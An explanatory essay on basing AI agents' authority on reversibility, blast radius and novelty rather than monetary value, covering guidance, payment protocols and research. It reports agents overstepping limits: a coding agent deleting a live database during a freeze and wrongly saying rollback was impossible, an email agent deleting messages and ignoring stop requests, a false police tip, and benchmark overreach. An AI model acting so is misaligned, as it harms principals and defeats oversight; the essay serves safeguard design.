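# Granting AI agents authority by whether their actions can be undone, rather than by their monetary value

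## What graduated authority means and what it can be based on

An AI agent is an AI model that can use tools to take actions, such as running code, sending messages, editing records or making payments. An organisation that lets an agent act for it has to decide which actions the agent may take alone, which require a delay or somebody's approval, and which it may never take. Graduated authority is a rule that assigns each action one of these levels of control. In the familiar version, the level depends on how much money is involved. A firm lets a junior buyer spend up to a certain sum and refers anything larger to a manager, and the same rule is easy to apply to an agent.

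Suppose a company requires approval for any action by an AI agent that costs more than $500. The agent would need approval to book a $4,000 venue, even if the company could cancel by phone free of charge for a day. But it could email the customer list to the wrong person without approval, because the email costs nothing. The company can't undo that disclosure once the person has read the list. Approval could instead depend on whether someone can undo the action, how much it can affect, or how much it differs from the agent's past actions.

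### Capability, authorization and approval

A tool call is one request by an agent to a tool, with its arguments, such as the recipient of a message or the sum to pay. Most permission rules apply to tool calls one at a time. The principal is the person or organisation for whom the agent acts and whose authority it uses. The gate is a check between the agent and its tools that allows, delays, refers or refuses a call before it runs. It has to be outside the agent so that it can block the delete tool, for example, even if the model ignores an instruction not to delete files. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends enforcing this kind of limit with access controls rather than written instructions.

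Capability is what the agent's tools make possible, authorization is what the principal permits, and approval is a person's consent to one action. An agent can have capability without the other two, as in a scenario from *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other cyber security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. An organisation gives an agent write access across its file system so it can install patches. A malicious insider from outside the IT group asks the agent to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. The agent had the capability to delete the logs, but nobody entitled to authorize the deletion had done so, and nobody had approved it.

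*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) draws a related distinction between an agent's tools, which define the actions open to it, and its configuration, which determines how far it acts without outside direction. The same coding agent can stop for consent at each step or run with its permission checks switched off. IMDA's term "action-space" covers both the tools and the permissions on them, so it combines capability with authorization. Keeping the two separate is better for setting levels of control, because the gate exists to stop an agent from taking actions it is capable of but not authorized to take.

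An approval can also become a standing permission, whether or not the user thought of it that way. IMDA describes CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, in which a user's approval to edit files lasts for one session, but approval of a shell command (an instruction typed to the operating system) can be permanent.

### The ladder of controls

Six levels cover most of what a gate can do with a call. Another organisation might reasonably place the examples at different levels.

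| Level | What the gate does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Act alone | Runs the call and logs it | Reading a project file |
| Act and notify | Runs the call and tells a person at once | Moving an internal meeting |
| Act after a delay | Announces the call, waits, and runs it unless someone cancels | Deleting an old backup |
| Ask one person | Holds the call until a named person agrees | Emailing a customer |
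| Ask several | Holds the call until enough designated people agree | Transferring the company's reserves |
| Never act | Refuses the call | Widening the agent's own permissions |

The second and third levels are similar but suit different actions. A notification arrives after the action, so it helps only within the undo window, the time during which someone can still reverse the action. A delay comes before the action, which gives people a chance to intervene even when the action cannot be undone, but it assumes that somebody reads the announcement. Asking a person removes that assumption but requires their attention, which declines when most requests are harmless.

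Published scales of autonomy resemble this ladder, but they usually describe a whole agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng, McDonald and Zhang (Knight First Amendment Institute), defines five levels by the user's role, from operator down to observer, and treats autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. Graduated authority applies that decision to each action, so one agent might read files without asking, need consent to email a customer, and have no access to payroll.

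Dayos, a business software company whose system IMDA presents as a case study, did this for its internal IT tickets. It scored every type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo the action, and whether a human could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of tickets, including password resets and access requests, without an engineer, subject to later audits. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. The remaining 10%, such as production deployments and permission changes, are off limits to the agent.

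Dayos treats access requests as fully reversible, which is questionable. It can revoke access that the agent should not have granted, but it cannot undo what the person read in the meantime. The case study also puts "permission modifications" in the forbidden tier without explaining how they differ from granting an access request.

### Four criteria

**Amount** is the money that an action moves or commits. A gate can usually read it from the arguments of the call and compare it with a fixed limit, which requires no judgement. But many harmful actions involve no money, and a gate that checks only the amount will let them through.

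**Reversibility** concerns what anyone can do after a mistake. An action is restorable if the principal or the agent can put the earlier state back exactly. It is compensable if they cannot do that but can make good the loss at a bounded, known cost, and irreversible if they can do neither. An action's class can change with time. The $4,000 booking is restorable for a day and, if the venue then charges a fixed cancellation fee, compensable after that. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) uses five classes rather than three and cautions that reversibility does not replace an assessment of severity. People can suffer serious harm before compensation reaches them.

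**Blast radius** is the set of people, records and systems that an action could affect if it were wrong. An agent might enter a wrong address in one customer's record, or it might overwrite every address in the database. The same backup may fix both mistakes, but the second could misdirect thousands of parcels before anyone restores the addresses.

**Novelty** is how far an action differs from those the agent has already taken without trouble. IMDA gives the example of an agent that picks a delivery route twice as long as the median, though the route may be fine. Novelty concerns how likely a mistake is, while the other criteria mainly concern how much harm it would do, so a familiar action can still be harmful.

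The criteria can give opposite results for an agent that has sent a monthly newsletter to 40,000 subscribers for two years. Sending it costs almost nothing and is familiar to the agent, so a rule based on amount or novelty would let the agent act alone. But nobody can recall the emails, and any error would reach every subscriber, so a rule based on reversibility or blast radius would require the agent to ask a person first.

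Designers can combine criteria, and some already do so without using monetary value. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades actions into twelve classes by reversibility and consequence, starting with reading data. Moving funds is the ninth class and counts as irreversible whatever the sum. The twelfth and highest class is creating or empowering other agents, which the scheme labels "amplifying". Because that label concerns how far an action's effects spread, it suggests that reversibility alone was not enough to rank the actions satisfactorily, even in a scheme built around it.

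### How common irreversible actions are

A rule based on reversibility is more practical if few actions are irreversible. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) provides a rough measurement. Anthropic had its model Claude classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which customers use to build their own products on Claude. By that classification, only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude also classified 80% as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way.

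That is one call in 125, or about 8,000 in the sample. If an agent made 1,000 calls a day with the same mix of actions, and its gate referred only the irreversible ones to a person, that person would receive about eight requests a day, few enough to read properly.

There are good reasons not to apply the number to any particular agent. Claude labelled the calls, and privacy constraints kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand, though they checked the labels against internal data where they could. Claude saw the conversation that led up to each call, but the researchers could not link calls into whole sessions, so they judged actions in isolation and may have missed harmful sequences made of innocuous steps. They also could not separate real use from tests, and some of the riskiest calls were probably security evaluations.

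The mix of work matters even more, because software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and programmers routinely keep earlier versions of their files, which they can restore. Sampling by call also gives extra weight to long runs of small edits. An agent that answers customers' letters would presumably have a far higher share of irreversible actions than 0.8%. Anthropic also treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds, having found that Claude sometimes detected involvement where there was none.

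Counting tools instead of calls gives a very different proportion. In a draft registry of 536 tools, Waghmare and Sufi label 115, or 21.5%, as irreversible. The two results are compatible, because an agent may have an irreversible tool and seldom use it. But the tools an agent has determine what it could do if something went wrong.

Tools that directly modify something outside the agent also make up a growing share of use. Stein examined 177,436 public tools built on the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software, and found that these tools' share of downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Downloads don't measure how often agents call a tool, and most of these tools serve medium-stakes tasks such as editing files, so the rise does not show that irreversible actions have become more common. But it does make Anthropic's figure, which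 describes traffic from late 2025 and early 2026, a weak guide to later deployments. An organisation would do better to count its own agent's calls.

### What official guidance asks for

Two government documents of May 2026 address the question directly. Both bring in reversibility, though neither makes it the sole basis for granting authority.

Version 1.5 of IMDA's framework lists reversibility among the factors that affect how severe a failure would be. An agent's changes are reversible if someone can easily undo them, which may not be possible if they trigger further obligations, such as a contract or a sale. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, and can reschedule them after an error, with one that emails people outside the organisation.

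In its section on oversight, IMDA tells organisations to define checkpoints that require human approval. It suggests including irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. It also suggests including high-stakes actions, atypical behaviour, and user-defined limits, such as requiring approval for purchases above a certain amount. If the approval system fails, or the agent attempts a new kind of action that no approval policy covers, IMDA suggests refusing the action by default.

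IMDA also uses monetary value in an earlier section, on levels of human involvement. There, it describes an agent that works alone until something fails or it reaches a critical step. Its examples of critical steps are payments over a set limit and the deletion of a database. This is hard to reconcile with the section on oversight, where payments of any size are an example of irreversible actions. A company could review every payment or only the large ones, depending on which section it followed. IMDA may mean the earlier section as a description of common practice and the later one as advice, but it does not say so.

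The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners set no monetary threshold in their guidance, which CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies involved, announced on 1 May. They call human supervision and approval an important control, "particularly where actions have high impact or are difficult to reverse". They also want system designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when an action needs approval. Their firmest instruction on approval, to prevent agents from carrying out high-impact actions without prior consent, mentions impact but not reversibility. They do ask organisations to classify actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility and to "apply appropriate safeguards", but they do not specify which safeguard belongs to which class.

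The agencies do give examples of actions that should wait for a person because an error would do serious harm: system resets, deletion of critical records, and network egress (traffic leaving the organisation's network). Egress would cover the email with the customer list and, taken literally, the venue booking too, since the agent makes it over the internet. Elsewhere the agencies recommend that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a human also approve those with high stakes.

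The agencies' general advice is more cautious than any ladder, because it limits agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Until security practices and standards mature, they want deployments to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". An engineer following this advice still has to work out which tool calls it applies to. IMDA asks whether a change is "easily reversed" and the agencies ask whether it is "difficult to reverse", but neither document specifies who must be able to reverse it or how soon.

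## Limits by amount: where they work and what they miss

A monetary limit usually combines up to four rules. A cap per transaction sets the largest single payment an agent may make, and a cap per period sets the largest total for a day, a week or a month. A list of approved payees restricts where the money can go. An approval threshold holds larger payments until a second person agrees. Each rule covers a weakness in the others. With only a $200 cap per transaction, an agent could still spend $200,000 by making a thousand payments. With only a monthly cap, it could send the whole month's budget to one fraudulent supplier. A second approver helps only if they can see what the payment will do. In the 2025 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, the people who signed the transaction could not see what it would do.

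Companies first applied limits by amount to people, with signing limits that rise with seniority and a second signature for the largest sums. With company cards, software later took over some of the checking. Visa lets a business block online purchases above a set amount, or all purchases in chosen countries, so a forbidden payment fails immediately instead of being discovered in next month's accounts.

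Visa and Mastercard both extended the idea to AI agents in April 2025. Visa promised in *Find and Buy with AI* that consumers could set spending limits and conditions for an agent. PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers* described these controls as dollar limits, merchant categories or real-time approval prompts. Mastercard promised consumers "complete control" over what an agent may buy.

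### What agent payment systems let a user cap

In September 2025, Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open specification for purchases by agents. An agent must present mandates, which are digitally signed permissions, to buy something. The merchant checks the Checkout Mandate, which covers what the agent buys. The company that supplies the card or account credentials checks the Payment Mandate, which covers how the agent pays.

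If the user is present, they approve the final basket and price. If the user is absent, they sign an "open" mandate beforehand that sets limits, and the agent later signs a "closed" mandate for one purchase. The companies receiving the mandates compare the two and reject a purchase that breaks a limit. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires conventional, deterministic code for this comparison because it treats the agent as a potential attacker.

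In AP2, the Checkout Mandate can restrict the merchants and the items in the basket. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines eight more limits. The user can set a price range, a total budget, and how often the agent may reuse the mandate. They can also restrict payments to certain payees, cards or accounts, payment services, and dates, and tie the payment to one checkout. None of the eight concerns refunds. AP2 allows new kinds of limit, so somebody could add "refundable purchases only", but merchants would have to state their refund terms in a form that code can check.

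Mastercard introduced a compatible system, Verifiable Intent, with Google in March 2026. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) describes it as a tamper-resistant record of what the user authorized. A draft submitted to the IETF, an internet standards body, lists limits on payees, amount ranges, budgets and recurrence. These limits are close to AP2's.

Visa's *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* (2025) describes a simpler instruction, which must include a description, an expiry time and an amount above which Visa declines the purchase. It can also include a preferred merchant, a quantity and a recurrence. When the agent later asks for the card credentials, it can attach the seller's cancellation, refund and dispute policies. The system can therefore carry information about reversibility, but the user can state a limit based on it only in the free-text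 description.

Agent wallets hold money, usually as stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies tied to the value of an ordinary currency. The wallet maker MetaMask, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and Circle, which issues the dollar stablecoin USDC, all offer such wallets. The payments company Stripe instead issues tokens that let a seller charge a buyer's stored card. The limits below come from Circle, Coinbase, MetaMask's *Outflow policy* and Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent*.

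| System | Limits on amount | Other limits |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Price range per payment, total budget | Payees, payment method, dates, frequency |
| Visa | Maximum per instruction | Expiry; optionally merchant, quantity and recurrence |
| Verifiable Intent | Amount range, budget | Payees, recurrence, merchants, items |
| Stripe | Maximum per token | Seller, expiry |
| Circle | Caps per transaction, day, week and month | Approved or blocked addresses |
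| MetaMask | Cap per rolling 24 hours | Two-factor approval above the cap |
| Coinbase | Caps per call and per session | Pay-per-use online services only |

None of these limits depends on whether the buyer could get the money back. They differ in who sets them. Only the user can change the Coinbase caps. With Stripe, the agent sets the maximum to match the transaction total, so the limit protects the buyer from a seller who overcharges but not from an agent that buys the wrong thing. Circle starts every wallet at 100 USDC a month and emails a one-time code to confirm any change. An agent that can read that mailbox could confirm the change itself, and email access is one of the more common permissions to give an agent.

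Some limits cover a whole plan. In an example from Mastercard, a coffee shop owner asks an agent to put the shop online. The agent proposes a plan with an estimated budget, the owner approves it by setting a spending limit, and the agent buys photographs, text, a domain name and web hosting without asking again. The owner might be able to cancel the hosting for a partial refund but be stuck with a misspelled domain name, yet a dollar spent on either counts the same against the limit.

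### The case for amounts

An amount is easy to read and leaves little room for disagreement. AP2 records prices in whole cents, so 27999 means $279.99, and any program can compare that with a $200 cap and get the same answer. People are more likely to disagree about whether an email is sensitive.

Checking the amount against a limit also works when the agent's judgement fails. *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Permission Model* (2026), from Auth0, a company that sells login and permission software, describes a support agent with general access to billing. A user asks it to refund a $10,000 order, and it does, because its access permits refunds of any size. Auth0's alternative stores a $50 limit outside the agent. A $75 refund then fails the check, whatever the model concluded, and the request goes to a person.

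A company can also add up amounts to find its worst case. If an agent may spend at most $200 per payment and make at most 10 payments a day, the company can lose at most $2,000 a day in direct payments. This limit holds whether the agent misread an invoice, followed instructions that an attacker hid in a web page, or made the same mistake ten times.

The last possibility matters because an agent's mistakes tend to repeat. The payments newsletter fintechpov, in *Authorizing AI Agents on Payment Rails That Don't Forgive*, considers a finance chief who proposes to budget for agents' errors as companies budget for fraud. It replies that fraud losses are predictable because they come from many independent events, whereas an agent can resolve one address wrongly and then use it for every later payment. This is a good objection to budgeting from an average, but it strengthens the case for a cap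 per period, which holds however closely the errors are related.

Even so, the amount is not always given in a data field. MetaMask has to simulate a cryptocurrency transaction and estimate its value in dollars. If an agent swaps $10 of one token for another and then swaps the result for a third, MetaMask counts $20 as having left the wallet, though the wallet still holds about $10. This overestimate errs on the side of caution. For transactions it cannot simulate, MetaMask recommends relying on lists of approved addresses instead.

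### Actions without a price

Several of the best-known agent failures involved actions that had no price, so a spending cap would not have stopped them. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He reported on X that the agent had deleted his live database, with records on more than 1,200 executives, during a freeze in which he had told it to change nothing. The agent then told him a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data.

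So the action could be undone, and the agent was wrong about that as well as about its permission to act. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would separate development databases from live ones. That measure limits what the agent can reach, and it would work equally well whether or not the agent could spend money.

On 23 February 2026, an open-source agent called OpenClaw deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, without her approval. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), she had asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete and then wait for her to approve. The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the agent appears to have lost her instruction to wait when it compressed its working memory. It kept deleting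 emails after she messaged it to stop. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote, and she had to run to the computer that hosted it.

Many mail services keep deleted messages in a trash folder for a few weeks, so the damage in a case like this depends on how the agent deletes them and how soon the owner notices, not on any price. A control that blocked deletions until Yue approved them would have worked even after the agent lost her instruction.

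The third incident affected people who had not chosen to use an agent. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed in October that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. The tip was marked as spam, so it may have done little harm. But according to Fortune, it took two months to detect and report, which the police called "unacceptable". Submitting a form is free, but a false tip that reached a detective could waste days of work or cast suspicion on an innocent person.

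An agent can also disclose sensitive information while spending little or no money. SmarterArticles describes AuthorizationBench, a test set that researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon University published in October 2026. In one of the cases behind it, a user lets an agent consult a programmers' forum about an error, but the agent uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 test runs. The researchers built the tests around situations likely to lead agents to overstep, so the rate is probably lower in ordinary use.

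Changing access rights can put money at risk without moving any. On Ethereum and similar blockchains, the owner of a token can grant an allowance, which moves nothing at the time but lets another party withdraw up to a certain sum later. Circle sensibly counts the full amount of an allowance when the agent grants it, but does not check withdrawals under allowances that already existed. MetaMask does not yet count permissions that the agent grants by signing a message, for instance through the widely used tool Permit2. An agent could therefore stay within its 24-hour cap while giving another party the right to withdraw much more.

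### Payments that stay under the cap

Splitting a payment gets around a per-transaction cap. At the company that requires approval above $500, an agent could pay for the $4,000 venue in eight instalments of $500 without needing approval. It might do this without trying to evade the rule, because the venue might invoice that way. Auth0's sample rule has the same weakness. It compares each refund with the agent's limit but keeps no running total, so it would allow ten $50 refunds on one order.

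Some services now charge agents a tiny sum for every request, so spending is split into small payments by design. fintechpov imagines an agent that keeps paying for out-of-date market prices. The agent can't tell, because a stale price looks like a fresh one and it doesn't already have the data to compare. At two cents a request and one request a second, it would spend $1,728 a day without any payment coming close to a $1 cap. fintechpov acknowledges that such payments are still rare. It recommends limiting total spending and checking that each purchase was useful before paying for the next.

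A cap per period deals with most of this, provided that somebody tracks the total and the cap covers every way the agent can spend. AP2's budget requires the checking software to add up all earlier purchases under the same mandate. The payments company Dakota warns that if each approved payee has a separate budget, adding a payee raises the total the agent can spend, even though nobody has approved a larger amount. Dakota therefore refuses to add a payee unless the rule also has an overall ceiling.

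An agent with a company card and a cryptocurrency wallet has two spending totals, and neither provider can see the other's, so neither can limit the combined amount. The company could do this by routing all payments through one system that tracks the total. Actions that involve no money can also seem harmless individually but cause harm together, and there is no common unit for adding them up.

### Equal sums, different rights of reversal

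Suppose an agent pays $1,000 to the wrong supplier. A limit by amount treats the payment the same on every payment system, but the company's chance of getting the money back ranges from good to almost none, depending on the system. fintechpov ranks card payments and some American bank debits as the most reversible, ordinary bank wires in the middle, and most cryptocurrency transfers and instant transfers without a right of recall as the least reversible. The table also lists the usual periods for reversal.

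| Payment system | How the payer can recover the money | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Visa or Mastercard card | Refund from the seller, or a dispute on listed grounds | Usually 120 days for a dispute |
| American bank debit (ACH) | Return of an unauthorised debit | 60 days for consumers, two banking days for companies |
| Instant bank transfer | Request to the recipient's bank, which may come back empty-handed | No general right once the transfer settles |
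| Cryptocurrency transfer | Recipient sends it back voluntarily | No right once the network confirms it |

The second row shows a large difference between consumers and companies, which disadvantages a business that reviews its agent's payments once a week. Fraud rules don't cover an agent's mistakes in instant transfers either. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most consumers whom a fraudster tricks into sending a bank transfer, but this doesn't apply when a software agent picks the wrong payee from a list, because no fraud is involved.

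Even within the 120 days, customers can dispute a card payment only for fraud, goods that never arrive, or goods that are faulty or not as described. Since October 2024, according to the card-issuing company Marqeta, Visa has required customers to return faulty or misdescribed goods, or try to, before disputing the payment. TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, points out that users have no grounds for a dispute if the agent buys a working product that matches its description but isn't the one they would have chosen.

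TinyFish also reports that Visa's April 2026 rules require agents' purchases to follow criteria set by the cardholder, and require records of the cancellation terms to be kept for at least 120 days. Those records should help a buyer who wants to cancel within the terms. But a mandate may hurt the buyer in a dispute. AP2's signed mandates are meant to serve as evidence of what the user authorized, so a purchase that meets every limit in the mandate will be harder to disown. For the most likely kind of agent mistake, the seller's refund policy therefore matters more than the payment system's dispute rules.

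Cryptocurrency has neither, and it adds ways for a payment to go wrong. In another example from fintechpov, an agent pays a supplier in USDC at the correct address but on the wrong blockchain, where the supplier does not control that address and so cannot reach the money. The amount is normal, the address is on the approved list, and a simulation succeeds because the transfer works.

fintechpov suggests sending a trivial sum first and waiting for the recipient to confirm, through some other channel, that it arrived. Careful treasury staff already do this. It turns a $1,000 mistake into one of a few cents, though only if the test uses exactly the same address, blockchain and token as the real payment.

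### Estimating the unrecoverable loss

What a limit ought to track is the loss that remains after everyone has tried to put the mistake right. Suppose that an action was a mistake. Let q be the chance that someone reverses it in time, r the cost of reversing it, and D the full damage if nobody does. The average unrecoverable loss, H, is then

H = q·r + (1 − q)·D

The first term covers the cases in which reversal works and costs only r. The second covers those in which it fails and the company bears D. (If a failed attempt also costs money, that cost belongs in D.)

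For the $4,000 venue, let q be 0.98, because the company can cancel by phone within a day, let r be $20 of staff time, and let D be $4,000. Then H is 0.98 × $20 plus 0.02 × $4,000, or about $100. For the customer list sent to the wrong person, q is 0, because the disclosure can't be undone once the recipient has seen the list. If D is $50,000 in legal costs, customer notices and lost business, H is also $50,000. The numbers are invented, but ranking the two actions by H reverses their ranking by price.

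H is the loss per mistake, so the expected loss per action is H times the chance of a mistake. At a 1% chance, the expected loss is about $1 for the booking and $500 for the email. Novelty would raise the chance of a mistake.

The formula also shows where a spending cap works. If nobody can reverse a payment and the only damage is the money lost, q is 0 and D is the price, so H equals the price. A stablecoin payment to a wrong address is almost exactly this case. It is therefore reasonable for the wallets to rely heavily on caps for transfers, but much less so for refundable bookings, where a cap overstates the damage, or for emails, which a cap doesn't limit.

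The value of q depends as much on someone noticing the mistake as on having the right to reverse it. TinyFish notes that under American rules, anyone who books a flight directly with an airline more than a week before departure has 24 hours to cancel without penalty. Gmail gives a sender up to 30 seconds to stop a message. A company that reads its agent's log only on Fridays will miss most 24-hour windows. If q, the chance of catching the wrong venue in time, fell from 98% to 50%, H would rise from about $100 to $2,010. H would pass $500 once q dropped below about 88%.

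The best argument for limits by amount is that q and D are much harder to know than a price. A company can estimate q for bookings from its record of cancellations, but it will have few records of leaked customer lists, and two competent people might estimate D for the same leak at $5,000 and $500,000. The company would also choose q and D itself, whereas the seller sets the price, so a manager who wanted fewer approval requests could choose convenient values.

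The reply is a stronger objection to using H as a precise limit than to using it to rank actions. Even if the true damage from the leaked list, D, were $5,000, it would still be about fifty times the roughly $100 loss from the booking. But a company that puts H at $400 for one action and $600 for another still doesn't really know which one should go to an approver. It can still keep a daily spending cap for both, because the cap limits direct payments even if the company's estimates of q and D are badly wrong.

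## Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

A company that cannot estimate q, the chance that someone reverses a mistake in time, can still sort its agent's actions into a few classes and choose a level of control for each. To do so, it needs a definition of "reversible" that two people would apply the same way. Research on planning has an exact definition, but it can leave out effects that matter a great deal to the company.

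### Reversibility in planning

Planning is the branch of AI in which a program searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, call an action reversible if some later sequence of actions, the reverse plan, restores the earlier state. If a[s] is the state that action a produces from state s, then the sequence π is a reverse plan when

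π[a[s]] = s

for every state s, within some chosen set, from which the agent could take the action.

Whether an action is reversible depends on which states are in the set. Deleting a file has a reverse plan, restoring the backup, only if a backup exists. Deletion therefore can't be classified as reversible or irreversible until someone specifies whether backups exist.

Actions that overwrite data are also harder to undo. If an agent sets a customer's address to 5 Mill Lane, the record looks the same whatever the old address was, so nobody can tell from it what to put back. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) builds on an earlier proof that if an action changes something its preconditions don't fix, no single reverse plan works from every state. The agent would need a different plan for each possible old address, and a note of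 what the old address was.

Actions can also fail or have several possible outcomes. Canonaco and colleagues therefore distinguish weak reversibility, where some route back exists after every outcome, from strong reversibility, where the agent is sure to get back eventually if it keeps trying. They also add a cost limit to each.

Canonaco and colleagues give the example of a shopping agent for which every action costs 1, except returning an item, which costs 10. Undoing "add to cart" always costs 1. Undoing an order before the item ships costs at least 3, because the agent has to cancel, find the item again and put it back in the cart. After the item ships, the agent has to return it instead of canceling, so the cost is at least 12. There is no maximum, because the item may sell out before the agent can add it to the cart, and the agent may then have to search and try again any number of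 times. They suggest that an agent act alone only if the maximum cost of undoing an action is small, and otherwise ask a person.

The strict definition makes the order seem harder to undo than it is, because a customer who returns something seldom wants it back in the cart. But it is useful to distinguish a possible route back from one with a maximum cost. Tests of 1,871 actions from standard planning problems found a route back for 900, but only 383 of those had a known maximum cost. For another 506, recovery was certain eventually but the cost had no limit, although 504 came from a single problem domain. The tests could not classify 813 actions.

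### Reversibility as a matter of degree

Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, began to treat whether an action can be undone as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no question. Their motive was practical, since a robot that knocks an object out of reach can't go on practising until a person puts it back.

*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains two policies together. One attempts the task, and the other learns to return everything to the start. Before the robot acts, the software checks the reset policy's expected reward after that action and blocks the action if the value is below a threshold. If a successful reset earns 1 and a failed one earns 0, this value is the probability that the reset will succeed. In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of manual resets by 78%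 without lengthening the task. On a simulated pushing task, the method needed half as many manual resets as ordinary training and eventually earned the same reward.

This method already allowed or blocked actions based on whether they could be undone. But its reset policy learns from experience and may miss a dangerous state early in training. Such mistakes are tolerable for a simulated robot, but a company can't let its agent learn by leaking the customer list.

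Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, dealt with a different weakness. Suppose a robot pays a penalty whenever it can no longer reach the baseline, which is the state that would exist if it had done nothing at the last step. Breaking one vase incurs the full penalty, so breaking ninety-nine more costs nothing extra. Their alternative, relative reachability, measures how much the action has reduced the robot's ability to reach other states:

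d(s; b) = (1/N) · Σ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the current state, b is the baseline, and the sum runs over all N possible states x. R(b; x) measures how easily the robot can get from b to x, with 0 meaning that it can't. Because of the "max", states that have become easier to reach add nothing to d. The robot's reward falls by d times a chosen weight, so it will still break eggs to make an omelette if the reward for the omelette is large enough.

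A room with two vases, each whole or broken, has four possible states. This example ignores how long it takes to get from one state to another. The robot can reach all four states while both vases are whole. After it breaks one vase it can reach two, so d is 0.5. After it breaks both it can reach only one, so d is 0.75. The measure distinguishes breaking one vase from breaking both, but it depends on the number of reachable states, not on the vases' value. By the same arithmetic, breaking ten vases out of a hundred gives a d of 0.999, and breaking the other ninety adds almost nothing.

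The choice of baseline also matters. If the penalty compares the current state with the starting state, the robot has a reason to stop people from changing anything. In one test, this led the robot to take a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer could eat it.

*There Is No Turning Back* (2021), by Grinsztajn and colleagues, estimates reversibility from past runs, without requiring the agent to practise resets. A program learns to put events from those runs in chronological order. If one event always comes first, such as an intact glass before a broken one, the change between them is probably irreversible. The agent then rejects actions whose estimated reversibility is too low. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the method for applying one threshold everywhere and for considering only a fixed stretch of time, so that it can miss a longer way back. The method also can't distinguish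 actions people can't undo from actions they never bother to undo. If a company's staff never reopen closed support tickets, closing a ticket would look irreversible.

All of these methods depend on what the state includes. If an agent posts the customer list on a public page and then deletes it, the page returns to its earlier state. A planner that tracks only the page would classify the post as reversible, even though people who read the list still know what was on it.

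### Three conditions and five classes

Waghmare and Sufi propose a practical test that covers this case. An action is exactly restorable only if all three of these conditions hold:

1. There is a full record of the prior state, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
2. The principal already has the authority to write that state back without anyone else's help.
3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

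An audit log may meet only the first condition. It can show exactly which permissions an agent changed, even if the principal has no right to change them back.

The test sorts actions into five classes, R0 to R4. The draft registry covers 536 tools across 20 Model Context Protocol servers, and the last column shows how many tools have each label.

| Class | Example | Default control | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
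| R0, no effect | Querying a database | Act alone | 333 (62.1%) |
| R1, restorable | Committing a change in Git, which keeps earlier versions of files | Act, then notify | 31 (5.8%) |
| R2, compensable | Creating a database table | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | 18 (3.4%) |
| R3, hard to recover | Closing a browser tab that may hold an unsaved draft | Ask every time | 39 (7.3%) |
| R4, irreversible | Sending a document to an outsider | Never act alone | 115 (21.5%) |

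The database table belongs in R2 because deleting it can leave a small trace in the database's internal records, which the principal may be willing to accept. R3, the least uniform class, covers actions that need a person or an outside process to undo, as well as every change to access or credentials, however quickly someone could reverse it. Dayos, by contrast, counts access requests as fully reversible.

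The default for R4 is less strict than the "never act" level of the ladder, since a person can still authorize the action. None of the five defaults uses a delay. The accompanying software is simpler. Unless a company configures it otherwise, it asks a person about R2, R3 and R4 actions and leaves R0 and R1 to the company's existing permissions.

### How arguments change a tool's class

A tool's effect can depend on its arguments. A file-editing tool, for example, may change a file or only preview the change. Waghmare and Sufi give each tool a base class that reflects its broadest effect, and add rules that lower the class for narrowly defined calls. The gate checks the rules in order and applies the first one that matches. A preview becomes R0, while a call with a missing or unexpected argument keeps the base class. A tool with neither a registry entry nor trusted labels of its own counts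 as R4.

The rules should describe calls that are known to be safe, because a call can contain no dangerous words and still be unsafe. For example, a database query that begins with SELECT usually only reads data, but it can call a function that writes some. Such details are easy to overlook. An AI model that helped review the registry rated a browser search tool R0 and missed an option that saves the output to a file.

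The software chose the expected class in all 738 checks of these rules. But the expected classes came from the rules themselves, so the checks show that the software follows the rules, not that the rules are right.

A company can also lower a tool's class, unless the tool discloses information, by copying the prior state before each call. If the copy fails, that call keeps the tool's original class.

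### What the registry adds to a read/write rule

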